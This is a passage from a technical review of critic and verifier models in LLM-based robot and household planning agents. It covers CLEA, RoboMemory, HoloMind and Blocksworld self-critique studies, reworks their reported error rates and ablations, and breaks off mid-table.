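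A success rate also doesn't show whether a trial failed because of a bad plan or a badly executed movement. *Verify2Act* (2026) separates the two causes for a small robot arm moving coloured blocks. Across the four methods it compares, planning errors caused at most 7% of trials to fail, while failed movements caused between 17% and 47% to fail. A critic that checked only the plan could have prevented few of those failures. Lei and colleagues don't separate the two causes, so some of CLEA's failed trials may have had sound plans.

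### The 18 rejections

Lei and colleagues also counted the critic's reasons for rejecting actions.

| Reason | Rejections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated action | 8 | 44.4% |
| Redundant action | 6 | 33.3% |
| Invalid action | 2 | 11.1% |
| Wrong plan | 2 | 11.1% |

CLEA's example of an outdated action comes from a planner that assumes an object is in the fridge when it isn't. Nothing has moved; as in TextWorld, the planner guessed wrong. CLEA calls the kitchen dynamic but describes no trial in which a person moved something while the robots were working. The eight rejections are therefore evidence that a critic can catch wrong guesses, but not that it can detect changes in the kitchen.

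Redundant actions were ones the robots had already done or no longer needed to do. The planner had overlooked information in its belief. The critic had the same belief, so its six rejections of redundant actions may have resulted more from a second reading of that text than from the image. Invalid actions were not in the format that the Python functions require. The two wrong plans were impractical from the start.

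The counts do not give a detection rate because the table leaves out bad actions that the critic accepted. The critic caught eight outdated actions, which would be all of them if the planner wrote eight but only a fifth if it wrote 40. Lei and colleagues also don't report how many actions the critic accepted in total, so the share of all actions it rejected is unknown.

Measuring a detection rate requires plans already known to be valid or invalid. *Guardian* built such a test by altering correct plans, for example by deleting a step or naming the wrong object. Guardian accepted 92% of the valid plans and caught 85% of the invalid ones. It caught every plan with contradictory steps but only 63% of those that used the wrong object. That weakness would not have been visible if the results had grouped only the rejections, as CLEA's do, and left out the misses.

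### When CLEA went wrong

Lei and colleagues list 20 problems caused by CLEA itself. A problem did not always make a trial fail, so there can be more problems than trials.

| Problem | Count | Printed share | Actual share of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid actions | 9 | 45% | 45% |
| Critic failures | 8 | 26.7% | 40% |
| Confusion between the robots | 3 | 15% | 15% |

The printed shares add up to only 86.7%. The 26.7% figure may be left over from an earlier count, since it equals eight out of 30.

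The eight critic failures include false acceptances and false rejections, but Lei and colleagues do not give the number of each. If all eight were false acceptances and all 18 rejections were correct, the critic caught 18 of 26 bad actions, or 69%. If all eight were false rejections, it had no recorded misses, but up to eight of its 18 rejections may have been mistakes, since the table of reasons has no row for mistaken rejections. Neither calculation includes unnoticed errors or the nine invalid actions.

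The critic rejected two invalid actions, while nine caused problems, so it caught about a fifth of them at most if it checked them all. The robots' software may have blocked some before they reached the critic. Either way, a simple format check would have dealt with invalid actions, the most common problem on the list.

In the remaining three cases, CLEA gave one robot an action meant for the other. Carrying out a language model's plans on several physical robots is still an open challenge, according to He, Wei and colleagues in *A Closed-Loop Multi-Agent Framework for Robust Multi-Robot Manipulation*.

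Lei and colleagues found that even when CLEA identified an error and its cause, its five skills often included no suitable way to correct it. For instance, the critic might correctly detect that a bottle is lying on its side, but CLEA has no skill for standing it up.

### When a person interferes

Two later experiments on real robots had a person disturb the task, which CLEA's trials did not. In the *Guardian* experiment, a robot put food in a box, arranged fruit on plates and stacked cups. In half the trials, a person moved an object or swapped it for the wrong one. When the critic detected a failure, the robot could retry up to three times. The table shows the combined results for the three tasks.

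| Critic | Successes without disturbance | Successes with disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| General vision-language model | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Same model trained on robot failures (Guardian) | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The untrained critic nearly tripled the number of successes when a person interfered, but successes fell on all three tasks when nobody did. The fall of six in 60 could be chance, but false rejections would have the same effect, and the Guardian team attributes it to the model's poor ability to tell success from failure. After training, the critic helped in both conditions. The value of a mediocre critic may therefore depend on how often the world changes during a task.

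Guo and colleagues had a robot put three fruits in a bowl while a person took the second fruit out of its gripper and returned it to the table. Without checks, the robot carried on as if it were still holding the fruit, but with them it detected the loss, picked the fruit up again and finished the task. Both versions used the same models and skills, so the difference came from the checks and the replanning they triggered.

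In a separate test, the robot had to stack blocks in a set order, and a person moved a block during the first grasp. Without any check, the robot never succeeded. With a single check at the end, it found the mistake only after building on it and needed extra moves to repair the stack. When it checked every action, it caught the mistake early. Guo and colleagues recommend frequent checks when later steps depend on earlier ones or when people may interfere, and fewer checks otherwise, because each check took about five seconds with Gemini 3 Flash and about 24 with Qwen-VL-Max.

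## RoboMemory and other critics in simulated homes

Twelve trials in one kitchen are too few to measure how much a critic contributes. In a simulated home, researchers can test an agent on the same hundred tasks with and without its critic. The simulator usually carries out commands such as "pick up the spoon", so the results depend mostly on planning and checking, and hardly on how well a gripper works.

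*RoboMemory* (Lei, Cai and colleagues, 2025) is CLEA's direct successor and has the same lead author. It keeps CLEA's planner and critic, gives them a larger memory, and changes one rule so that the agent cannot replan forever without acting.

### Letting the first action through

Lei and colleagues found in their experiments that the original design can get stuck in an endless loop, in which the critic rejects the first action of every new plan. STMA's pseudocode allows this loop.

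The agent can get stuck replanning endlessly only if the critic keeps making the same mistake. For example, the critic might misread an image and therefore reject every sensible action. Replanning doesn't change the image, so the critic will probably misread it again. Occasional mistakes only delay the agent. If the critic wrongly rejects a good first action with probability q, independently each time, the agent needs an average of q/(1 − q) extra plans before it can act, which is 0.11 at q = 0.1 and 1 at q = 0.5.

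RoboMemory's remedy is to carry out the first action of every new plan without consulting the critic. The loop runs as follows:

1. Two model calls, running in parallel, turn the latest image into a short description and a set of search queries for the memory.
2. The planner receives the task, the image and the retrieved memories, and writes a sequence of actions.
3. The agent carries out the first action unchecked.
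4. The agent takes a new image and updates its memory.
5. The critic receives the next action, the task, the new image and freshly retrieved memories. If it accepts, the agent carries out the action and returns to 4. If it rejects, the agent drops the rest of the plan and returns to 2.

Every planner call now leads to at least one action. The simulator stops each task after 30 actions, so the agent can make at most 30 plans.

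The rule also saves calls. The first action in a plan needs a planner call, and each later action needs a critic call. Twenty actions in plans of five therefore take four planner calls and 16 critic calls, the same total as a step-by-step agent and four fewer than STMA. Each rejection adds one critic call. If the critic rejected everything, RoboMemory would become a step-by-step agent with a useless check after each action, and it would make about 40 calls.

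These totals exclude the memory, which RoboMemory updates after every action. RoboMemory's critic would therefore have information about the empty pantry shelf that STMA's critic could miss, as long as the image description included it.

### What the rule leaves unchecked

The first action of a plan is the least likely to be outdated, because the planner has just written it from the current image. But if the critic skips that action, it can't catch one that was wrong from the start. With five-action plans and no rejections, a fifth of all actions go unchecked. Each rejection raises that share because it starts a new plan. If the critic rejected the third action of every plan, half the actions the agent carried out would be unchecked.

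The rule also weakens the critic's veto. If the critic rejects "pick up the apple" because the bowl holds only pears, and the planner's new plan begins with the same action, the agent carries it out anyway. In a simulator this wastes a step, but an agent that could delete files or drop a jar would need a safer rule.

Other remedies, such as LLM-Cave's rule that lets the critic override the planner, keep the check on first actions. A designer could instead limit consecutive rejections, so that a first action goes through unchecked only after, say, two plans have failed. RoboMemory's ablations don't compare its rule with any of these remedies or with the original loop.

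### A hundred tasks with and without the critic

The main test used EB-ALFRED, a simulated household in EmbodiedBench, a collection of tests for agents that work from images. A typical task is to put a plate holding a spoon on the kitchen table. The agent receives an image after each action and replies with a command such as find, pick up, open or slice. Lei and colleagues used 50 basic tasks and 50 long ones. The language model was Qwen2.5-VL-72B throughout.

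| Agent | All 100 tasks | Basic tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B alone | 42% | 50% | 34% |
| RoboMemory | 67% | 68% | 66% |
| RoboMemory without the critic | 55% | 60% | 50% |
| RoboMemory without long-term memory | 57% | 66% | 48% |
| RoboMemory without spatial memory | 47% | 52% | 42% |

These figures come from the first version of the paper. In a 2026 revision, the average success rate on EmbodiedBench is 70.5%, compared with 44.0% for the Qwen2.5-VL-72B baseline.

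The first version also overstated RoboMemory's lead over the best closed model. The lead was three points, because the paper's own table shows Gemini 1.5 Pro at 64%. The paper reported five points by treating Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which completed 62%, as the best closed model. Both closed models date from 2024, and the comparison is now only of historical interest.

The system completed 12 fewer of the 100 tasks without the critic. If the two runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about one point worse with the critic to 25 points better. Both runs used the same tasks, which usually makes a comparison more precise, but calculating the gain in precision would require the result of each task. This is stronger evidence than the 12 kitchen trials or the 32 cooking games, and the effect is in the same direction. The critic again accounts for about half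 of the system's advantage, and memory matters at least as much. Some of the 20-point drop without spatial memory may occur because the critic also relies on that memory.

Without the critic, the agent completed four fewer basic tasks and eight fewer long ones. A larger drop on long tasks is expected, since they give a plan more opportunities to go wrong, but the numbers are small. As in the STMA and CLEA ablations, the 12-point difference could come from interrupting plans at all rather than from the critic's judgement.

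### Loops made of real actions

Skipping the first check guarantees that the agent acts, but the agent can still fail to make progress. In one failed task, the agent had to cook a slice of tomato and throw it away. It cut the tomato with a knife, but the planner left out the step of putting the knife down. Robots in EB-ALFRED can hold only one object, so the agent could not pick up the slice. The critic let the plan continue, and the agent heated the knife in the microwave and spent steps 13 to 30 in a loop. In another task, the agent had to put two CDs in a drawer. It kept picking up the one it had already put there, although its memory correctly recorded that the CD was in the drawer.

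The critic did rescue the task with the plate and spoon, though rather late. The agent had put a spoon on the plate and picked the plate up, but the planner then told it to fetch another spoon. The critic judged this redundant, but the agent had already put the plate down and picked up the second spoon by the time that judgement took effect. The agent then dropped the spoon, picked up the plate again and finished the task. The detour took six steps.

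A similar loop occurred in tests of fifteen tasks with a real robot. The robot had to put a banana in an oven. From the fourth step to the fifteenth, it drove between the same three places and never tried the counter where the banana was. Each trip was possible and could have served the goal, so a critic judging one action at a time was unlikely to reject any of them. Checking for progress, for example by counting unsuccessful visits to the same place, would address this more directly. On the second attempt, RoboMemory's long-term memory supplied a record of the failed search, and the robot went to the counter and succeeded.

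A critic also helps only if the planner uses its verdict. When Lei and colleagues examined the failed tasks, they found that planning errors were the most common, and that the planner sometimes did not use either the memory or the critic's output. On the real robot, the vision-language models recognized still objects well but often failed to detect from video that an action had gone wrong.

### Pass, refine or replan

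The critics described so far can only accept or reject an action, and a rejection discards the rest of the plan, which is excessive when the problem is small. *When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes HoloMind, an agent whose critic has three verdicts. "Pass" lets the agent continue. "Refine" asks for a local adjustment, such as turning the camera or changing how the robot attempts an action. "Replan" sends the problem back to a planner.

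HoloMind has two planners. The high-level one divides an instruction into goals and records which goals depend on others. The low-level one turns each goal into smaller steps, and an executor translates these into movements. The critic monitors all three and explains its verdicts in writing, so it can send a problem back to the component best able to fix it.

Suppose the instruction is "Pick up the apple on the table" and the camera shows no apple. The apple may be somewhere else, or the camera may be pointing the wrong way. HoloMind's critic first has the executor turn the robot. If the apple still doesn't appear, the critic passes the problem to the high-level planner, which reevaluates the task.

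Some arithmetic shows why the order matters. Suppose the agent starts with an 80% belief that the apple is on the table, and the camera covers half of the tabletop. Failing to see the apple lowers that belief only to 67%:

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) = 0.67

A critic that rejected the plan at this point would be wrong two times out of three. Turning the camera to the other half of the table takes little effort and shows whether the plan is correct. If that half is also empty, the belief falls to zero and the agent should replan.

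A graded verdict is therefore most useful when the critic is uncertain because it lacks information. It would not help in the tomato case, where the critic failed to detect any problem.

### The critic in long household tasks

Zhu and colleagues tested HoloMind on LongAct, a set of 300 household routines in simulated homes with several rooms. A routine combines about nine goals, such as putting a laptop on a desk, bringing coffee and switching on a lamp. People need more than 500 steps to finish one, and agents often take over 2,000. The simulator supplies distances and labels the objects in the image, so agents don't have to recognize objects themselves.

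Goal completion is the share of checklist objects that are in the right place and condition at the end, and full success requires all of them to be. The ablations removed one component at a time from a version that used Qwen3-VL-32B throughout.

| Version of HoloMind | Goal completion | Full success | Navigation steps | Manipulation steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 51.2% | 15.0% | 1,692 | 28.7 |
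| Without high-level planner | 32.6% | 12.2% | 1,435 | 24.5 |
| Without episodic memory | 51.3% | 17.7% | 2,221 | 36.3 |
| Without critic | 29.2% | 6.54% | 2,018 | 222 |

Removing the critic hurt performance the most. The percentages for full success are consistent with a test of about 107 tasks, which would mean 16 successes with the critic and seven without it. If the critic made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. The 22-point fall in goal completion is harder to attribute to chance, because each task contributes several objects to that measure.

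The number of manipulation steps rose almost eightfold without the critic, most likely because the agent kept repeating actions that could not work. In one run with the critic, the agent failed to slice some bread. The critic attributed the failure to the bread not resting on a surface and recommended a correction. Without that diagnosis, an agent may try the same action again.

HoloMind's critic detects failures, explains them, triggers replanning and stores successful corrections for later use. The ablation removes all four functions at once, so it can't show how much detection, explanation and replanning each contribute, or whether three verdicts work better than two. The stored corrections probably contribute little to goal completion, since removing the episodic memory left it unchanged, although the critic also keeps its own collection of past failures.

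A second experiment tested which component benefits most from a stronger model. It began with the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B in every role, then replaced one component at a time with the 32B version. A stronger critic raised goal completion from 24.5% to 28.5%, while a stronger low-level planner raised it to 42.8%. Full success rose from 2.80% to 6.54% with the stronger critic and to 7.47% with the stronger planner, but these are differences of only a few tasks.

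So this agent needs a critic, but gains much less from a better one than from a better planner. This may be because many failures are easy to notice, while finding a plan that works is harder. For example, if the robot tries to slice bread and the bread stays whole, even a weak critic can detect the failure.

The larger critic still missed less obvious failures. In one example, the agent put a book in the wrong place and nothing flagged the mistake. When the agent later tried to pick up a second book, its record no longer matched the room. The critic could not produce a correction and returned control to the planner, and the task ended.

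### Impossible actions and pointless ones

HoloMind's verdicts differ in how much of the plan the agent has to reconsider. *DDCG*, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, instead separates two reasons for objecting to an action. The action may break a physical rule, as when the agent tries to put an apple into a closed fridge, or it may be possible but a poor choice, as when the agent searches the bathroom for an apple.

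These faults need different repairs. For the closed fridge, the planner should keep its goal and add a step to open the door. For the bathroom, it should search somewhere else. If the critic only rejects the plan, the planner can't tell which repair to make, a problem that Ma and colleagues call signal confounding. It might abandon the fridge or add more steps to its search of the bathroom.

Their system has two critics. The feasibility critic, C_F, judges whether an action is physically allowed. The quality critic, C_Q, judges how useful the action is, given that it is feasible. In effect, the planner looks for the action a that does best on this problem:

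maximize C_Q(a), subject to C_F(a) = true

The feasibility limit rules out impossible actions, however useful they would be. The quality critic then helps the planner choose among the remaining actions. Neither part requires retraining the language model.

Separating the feasibility and quality critics makes the agent depend heavily on the feasibility critic. If that critic wrongly classifies a fridge door as stuck, the agent loses every plan that involves the fridge, even those the quality critic would have rated highly. Separation should also help least in systems whose critics already explain their judgments. For example, STMA's critic can report that the fridge is closed, which identifies what the planner needs to repair.

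Ma and colleagues tested the method in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities. They report significant improvements in task success and in the share of plans the simulator could carry out, but their abstract doesn't give the size of either gain. A useful ablation would compare the two critics with a single critic that writes equally detailed feedback, so that the planner gets the same kind of information from both designs.

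### When a check has little left to catch

In a simulated home where the planner has nearly complete information, checks during the task added much less. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Bridging Values and Behavior*, 2026) built ValuePlanner, an agent that receives no instructions and chooses its own goals. Its seven values, which include comfort, achievement and care for the home, have fixed weights. A language model awards each run's gains on these values, and the run's score is their weighted sum.

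Before the agent acts, one model call proposes a list of subgoals, such as having a cup filled with water. A critic then looks for subgoals that add little value, break the simulator's rules, or could be combined. The first model revises the list, and the exchange repeats for a fixed number of rounds, so this critic can't cause endless replanning.

| Critic rounds before acting | Average value score |
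|---|---|
| 0 | 12.42 ± 4.71 |
| 2 | 14.61 ± 6.90 |
| 4 | 17.08 ± 7.15 |

Four rounds of criticism raised the average score by 38%, but the size of the gain is uncertain because scores varied widely and the experiment used only ten scenarios. The criticism came before the agent had acted, when the critic had no newer observation than the planner, so any benefit must come from reconsidering the same facts, as in LLM-Cave.

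ValuePlanner then passes each subgoal to Fast Downward, a conventional planning program that searches for a sequence of actions whose written preconditions are all satisfied. Zhang and colleagues treat a failed search as proof that the agent can't reach the subgoal. But they stop each search after 15 seconds, so some searches may fail only because time ran out.

During the task, another model call, named Adjustment, re-examines the remaining subgoals after every completed subgoal and after failures. It runs less often than a critic called before every action, but it serves a similar purpose.

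| Version | Execution failures | Average value score |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 5.13% | 18.30 ± 7.94 |
| With adjustment | 2.97% | 17.08 ± 7.15 |

Adjustment prevented about two failures in every hundred, a 42% relative reduction from an already low rate. The average value score was slightly lower with adjustment, but the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. Zhang and colleagues consider the two failure rates comparable and argue that adjustment mainly makes the agent's behaviour more coherent, for example by avoiding repeated trips across the house. They acknowledge that the value score doesn't fully capture this benefit, and the ablation includes no other measure of it.

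The failure rate is low partly because ValuePlanner receives a complete list of the 94 objects in the house and the facts about them, so it never opens a drawer and finds it unexpectedly empty. Fast Downward's plans also open a closed fridge before taking milk from it, and nobody else moves anything in the house. An action can still fail if the written rules don't match the simulator, but plans can fail in few other ways.

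A simple calculation shows how much the failure rate matters. Let f be the share of actions that would fail, d the share of those that the critic catches, and r the share of good actions that it wrongly rejects. Let L be the cost of a failure, R the cost of an unnecessary replan and k the cost of one check. Checking each action is worthwhile if

f·d·L > (1 − f)·r·R + k

The same critic can be worth using in one home but not in another, depending on how often actions would fail without it. If 5% of actions would fail, a critic that catches 90% of bad actions and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones is worth using only if a failure is worse than 2.1 unnecessary replans plus 22 checks. If 30% would fail, the threshold drops to about a quarter of a replan plus 3.7 checks.

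LongAct is closer to the second case, because the agent has to find objects and its actions often fail. ValuePlanner would probably face that case too in a real kitchen, where its list of objects would have to come from camera images. If a closed fridge were wrongly detected as open, Fast Downward would produce a logically correct plan based on that error.

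## Blocksworld and TEACh: how well language models judge plans on paper

Counting a critic's false acceptances and false rejections requires plans already known to be valid or invalid. CLEA's trials had no such plans. Researchers get them from planning puzzles, where a program can check whether a plan is valid, or by labelling recorded plans by hand.

### A puzzle with an exact checker

In Blocksworld, an agent with one hand rearranges stacks of blocks. It can pick a block up from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. Each of these four actions has preconditions. For example, the agent can pick up a block only if its hand is empty, the block is on the table and nothing is on top of it. The problem states where every block is, and nothing moves unless the agent moves it.

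A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and the final arrangement satisfies the goal. The program VAL tests both conditions by simulating the plan symbolically, as *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes. It keeps a list of facts, checks each action's preconditions against it, and updates the list with the action's effects. Given a correct description of the problem, VAL doesn't make mistakes, so researchers can grade a language model's verdicts against VAL's.

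Checking a plan this way is much less work than finding one, because the checker follows a single sequence of actions while a planner has to search among many. Some researchers therefore expected language models to be better critics than planners. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) doubted this in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, arguing that if a model answers by approximate retrieval of text from its training data, it doesn't matter which task would be easier for an algorithm.

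### What GPT-4's approval was worth

Valmeekam and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 100 Blocksworld problems. One call to the model wrote a plan and another checked it. If the critic rejected the plan, the planner received the critic's feedback and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, they also ran the loop with VAL as the critic and scored a single attempt with no critic.

| Method | Valid final plans | Average number of plans written |
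|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no critic | 40 of 100 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4 as critic | 55 of 100 | 3.48 |
| VAL as critic | 88 of 100 | 4.18 |

Self-critique beat a single attempt, but it also gave the planner more attempts. With VAL as the critic, the same planner solved 33 more problems than with self-critique, so it could often write a valid plan if the critic didn't accept an invalid one first.

| Final plan | GPT-4 accepted | GPT-4 rejected |
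|---|---|---|
| Valid (55) | 54 | 1 |
| Invalid (45) | 38 | 7 |

GPT-4 accepted nearly every valid plan, but also most of the invalid ones. Of the 92 plans it accepted, 38 (41%) were invalid. Its acceptance was very weak evidence that a plan was valid, since 59% of the plans it accepted were valid, compared with 55% of all final plans.

GPT-4 accepted 38 of the 45 invalid final plans (84%), but that rate doesn't apply to all the invalid plans it judged. The loop stops as soon as the critic accepts a plan, so nearly every final plan is one the critic accepted. At 3.48 plans per problem, GPT-4 wrote about 348 plans and rejected 248 of them before the final round. If all 248 were invalid, it wrongly accepted only 38 of 293 invalid plans, or 13%. If some of them were valid, the false-acceptance rate was higher, and GPT-4 also made false rejections that the table leaves out.

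Even a 13% rate of accepting bad plans is a serious problem in a loop like this, because each new plan gives the critic another chance to make a mistake. On a problem that the planner can't solve, the chance that the critic accepts at least one of 15 bad plans is 1 − 0.87¹⁵, or 88%, if its mistakes are independent. Any agent that replans until its critic accepts a plan, including STMA, runs this risk.

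### Four puzzles and a faulty table

The same group extended the experiment to other puzzles in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024). They added the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and graph colouring, in which no two linked points of a network may share a colour. They also used Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules of Blocksworld but gives everything a misleading name, so that "pick up" becomes "attack". GPT-4 was again both planner and critic.

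| Puzzle (100 problems each) | One attempt | GPT-4 as critic | Exact critic that explains the first error | Exact critic, 15 fresh attempts, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

An exact critic helped on all four puzzles. Self-critique lowered the score on three of them, though only the drop in graph colouring is too large to be explained by chance. There, GPT-4 rejected correct answers, so the loop discarded them and ended with worse ones. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings.

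GPT-4 also rejected nearly all the valid plans in Mystery Blocksworld (100 of 103). Its accuracy was still 79.6%, because 397 of the 500 test plans were invalid. A critic that rejected every plan would have scored 79.4%. With the ordinary names, GPT-4 rejected only 24 of 155 valid plans, which suggests it relied on familiar words as well as the rules.

Explanations seem to help on Blocksworld, provided they are correct. In Stechly and colleagues' experiments, the planner solved 60% of the problems when the exact critic reported only that the plan was wrong, and 87% when it named the first impossible action and the unmet precondition. The gap in the 2023 experiment was smaller but in the same direction, 74% against 86%. Stechly and colleagues' own Blocksworld results therefore don't fit their conclusion that the content of the feedback hardly matters, which they drew because fresh attempts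 with an exact critic did about as well as attempts guided by explanations.

GPT-4's explanations of why plans would fail were mostly wrong. Given 100 plans that contained an impossible action, it rejected 70 but correctly identified the action and its unmet precondition in only eight. Given 40 such plans that it had written itself, it rejected 25 and explained none of them correctly. STMA and CLEA both pass their critics' reasons to the planner, so a critic of this quality would often lead the planner to fix the wrong problem.

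The Blocksworld line in the study's main table of critic accuracy contains an error. It lists 64 false acceptances among 345 invalid plans and 24 false rejections among 155 valid ones. That makes 88 mistakes in 500, for an accuracy of 82.4%, but the printed accuracy is 71.8% (359 of 500). The lines for the other three puzzles add up. An appendix breaks the Blocksworld plans down by type:

| Type of plan | Correct verdicts |
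|---|---|
| Valid, prepared for the test | 78 of 100 |
| Contains an impossible action | 70 of 100 |
| Possible, but misses the goal | 98 of 100 |
| Random actions | 100 of 100 |
| Written by GPT-4, valid | 53 of 55 |
| Written by GPT-4, invalid | 28 of 45 |

These add up to 427 correct verdicts, or 85.4%, with the same 24 false rejections but only 49 false acceptances. The main table has 15 more false acceptances, which is also the number of GPT-4's own impossible plans that the critic passed, so the table may have counted those plans twice. The breakdown doesn't explain the stated accuracy of 71.8%, which Stechly and colleagues repeated in the 2025 conference version. GPT-4's accuracy was probably between 82% and 85%, at least ten points higher.

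The critic did much worse on plans from its own model, missing 17 of the 45 invalid plans that GPT-4 had written (38%), compared with 32 of the 300 that the experimenters had prepared (11%). Selection may explain part of this gap. GPT-4's plans were split into 55 valid and 45 invalid, the same as the final plans of the 2023 loop, and if these are the same plans, most of them had already got past the critic once. Still, a critic tested on deliberately damaged plans, as Guardian was, may look better than it would when checking a real planner.

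### Making the critic write out every state

The prompts in these studies mostly asked for a verdict and feedback without telling the model how to check a plan. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, a Google DeepMind study, gave the critic a procedure. Their prompt contains the rules of the puzzle in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems, and three instructions for every action in the plan:

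1. Find the action's preconditions in the rules.
2. Check whether they are met.
3. Apply the action and write out the resulting state.

The critic must go through every action and end by stating that the plan is correct, that it is wrong, or that it doesn't reach the goal. The language model is carrying out VAL's procedure in writing. The planner then receives its failed plans and the critiques before it tries again, up to ten times.

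One of their examples starts with blocks 4, 1, 2 and 5 stacked from bottom to top and block 3 on the table. The goal is to have 1 on 4, 2 on 5 and 3 on 2. The first plan puts block 3 on block 2, then tries to pick up block 2 at step nine. The critic has recorded where block 3 went, so it identifies block 2 as covered and rejects the plan. It also writes that block 2 isn't on the table, which is false but doesn't affect the verdict. It then finds different errors in the second and third plans and accepts the fourth, which is valid.

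The fourth plan reaches the goal, then lifts block 1 off block 4 and puts it back. These last two actions are pointless, but the plan still passes because the prompt's only criteria are that each action is possible and that the plan reaches the goal.

The main experiments used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. Besides Blocksworld, they included Logistics, in which trucks and planes deliver packages, and Mini-Grid, in which a robot uses keys to get through rooms.

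| Problems | One attempt | Self-critique | Exact critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, hard | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-Grid | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
| Mini-Grid, hard | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

On most of these problems, self-critique achieved most of what an exact critic would have. When five critic calls voted on each plan, the score on the smaller Blocksworld problems rose to 89.3%, about two points below the exact critic's score. The method also raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o's from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma 2 27B, a much smaller model, did not improve on Blocksworld.

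More attempts alone can't explain these gains. On 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks, Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of the critic's prompt one after another while keeping the number of allowed attempts the same.

| Critic's prompt | Problems solved | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| Without the puzzle's rules | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| Also without the three instructions | 64.0% | 4.1 |
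| Also without the order to verify each action | 57.5% | 3.4 |

A single attempt solved about 56% of these problems, so the last critic added almost nothing, even though its prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. It also used the fewest calls, because it accepted plans sooner. Few replans can therefore mean either good plans or a lenient critic.

This only partly overturns the earlier results. Bohnet and colleagues also ran Gemini 1.5 Pro with the older study's prompts, one worked example and problems in ordinary English, and self-critique raised the score from 18.5% to only 19.2%. With step-by-step checking and PDDL, self-critique raised it from 39.2% to 65.0%. The older finding thus holds for a newer model under the older conditions, and much of the disagreement comes from how the problem is written and how the critic has to check the plan.

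The critic's remaining mistakes were mostly invalid plans that it accepted, as with the final plans from 2023. It rarely rejected a valid plan. On problems with up to seven blocks, replacing it with an exact critic would still have raised the share of problems solved by 13 percentage points.

Later models have closed most of that gap. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, asked two OpenAI models whether plans from PlanBench, a collection of planning tests, were valid. GPT-5 was right 99.59% of the time and GPT-4o 80.37%. About one in 300 of the plans GPT-5 accepted was invalid. GPT-4o mostly erred by rejecting valid plans, turning down 32% of them.

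Ramani and colleagues also had the models translate each plan into a formal description for an exact checking program. This made GPT-5 slightly worse. Nearly 7% of its translations produced no verdict, and the rest were right 95.89% of the time. The program made no errors of logic, but some of the descriptions it received were wrong. So for a current model, judging a plan from complete written rules is close to a solved problem, and an exact checker helps only if the description is reliable.

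### TEACh: judging household plans

Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, used human labels for household plans because no list of rules can settle whether, for example, a person making breakfast needed to pick up the remote control. The plans came from TEACh, a collection of recordings in which people operate an agent in a simulated home. They marked the mistakes by hand in 100 episodes, which covered 15 kinds of task and contained 1,408 actions. They wanted to clean the recordings so that robots could learn from them by imitation.

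A judge model reads the goal and the list of actions, then comments on each action. It can tag an action for removal if it is irrelevant, repeated or contradictory, and it can report that a necessary action is missing. A planner model makes the changes and returns the list to the judge, for up to five rounds. Neither model receives images or has access to the simulator.

The study measures the judges by recall and precision. Recall is the share of real errors that the judge flags, so a judge with 80% recall misses a fifth of them. Precision is the share of its flags that point to real errors. The Blocksworld studies instead treat a valid plan as the "positive" case, so their false positives are missed errors here.

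In the table, the ranges for repeated judging cover four different planner models.

| Judge | Recall, one pass | Precision, one pass | Recall, repeated | Precision, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 80% | 93% | 85–90% | 80–91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% | 62–68% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 74% | 90% | 84–89% | 96–99% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout (Meta) | 74% | 85% | 75–81% | 89–93% |
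| Rule-based program | 22% | 71% | not tested | not tested |

All four models did far better than the rule-based program, though one weak set of rules is not enough to judge rule-based checks in general. The paper's headline figures of "up to 90% recall and 100% precision" come from two different judges. When o4-mini reached 90% recall, its precision was 80%, and DeepSeek-R1's recall never exceeded 68%.

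Repeating the process raised recall by about 5.5 points on average. Most of the gain came from Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, though o4-mini also became less precise while Gemini 2.5 became more precise. DeepSeek-R1's recall fell slightly with three of the four planners.

An action list settled when the judge had no more objections to it. Within one round, 62% of the lists had settled, followed by 89% within two and 96.5% within three. The conference poster by Hariharan and colleagues adds 98.5% and 99.7% for the last two rounds, and describes the lists that settled within three rounds as "fixed". But a judge that overlooks a third of the errors will stop objecting while some remain. In the 2023 Blocksworld experiment, 92 of the 100 loops ended in agreement, and 38 of those 92 ended with an invalid plan.

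### Cautious and aggressive judges

DeepSeek-R1 flags an action only in clear cases, while o4-mini flags actions more readily. We can illustrate the difference by applying the measured rates to a hypothetical set of recordings with 200 errors.

| Judge | Errors caught | Errors missed | Mistaken flags |
|---|---|---|---|
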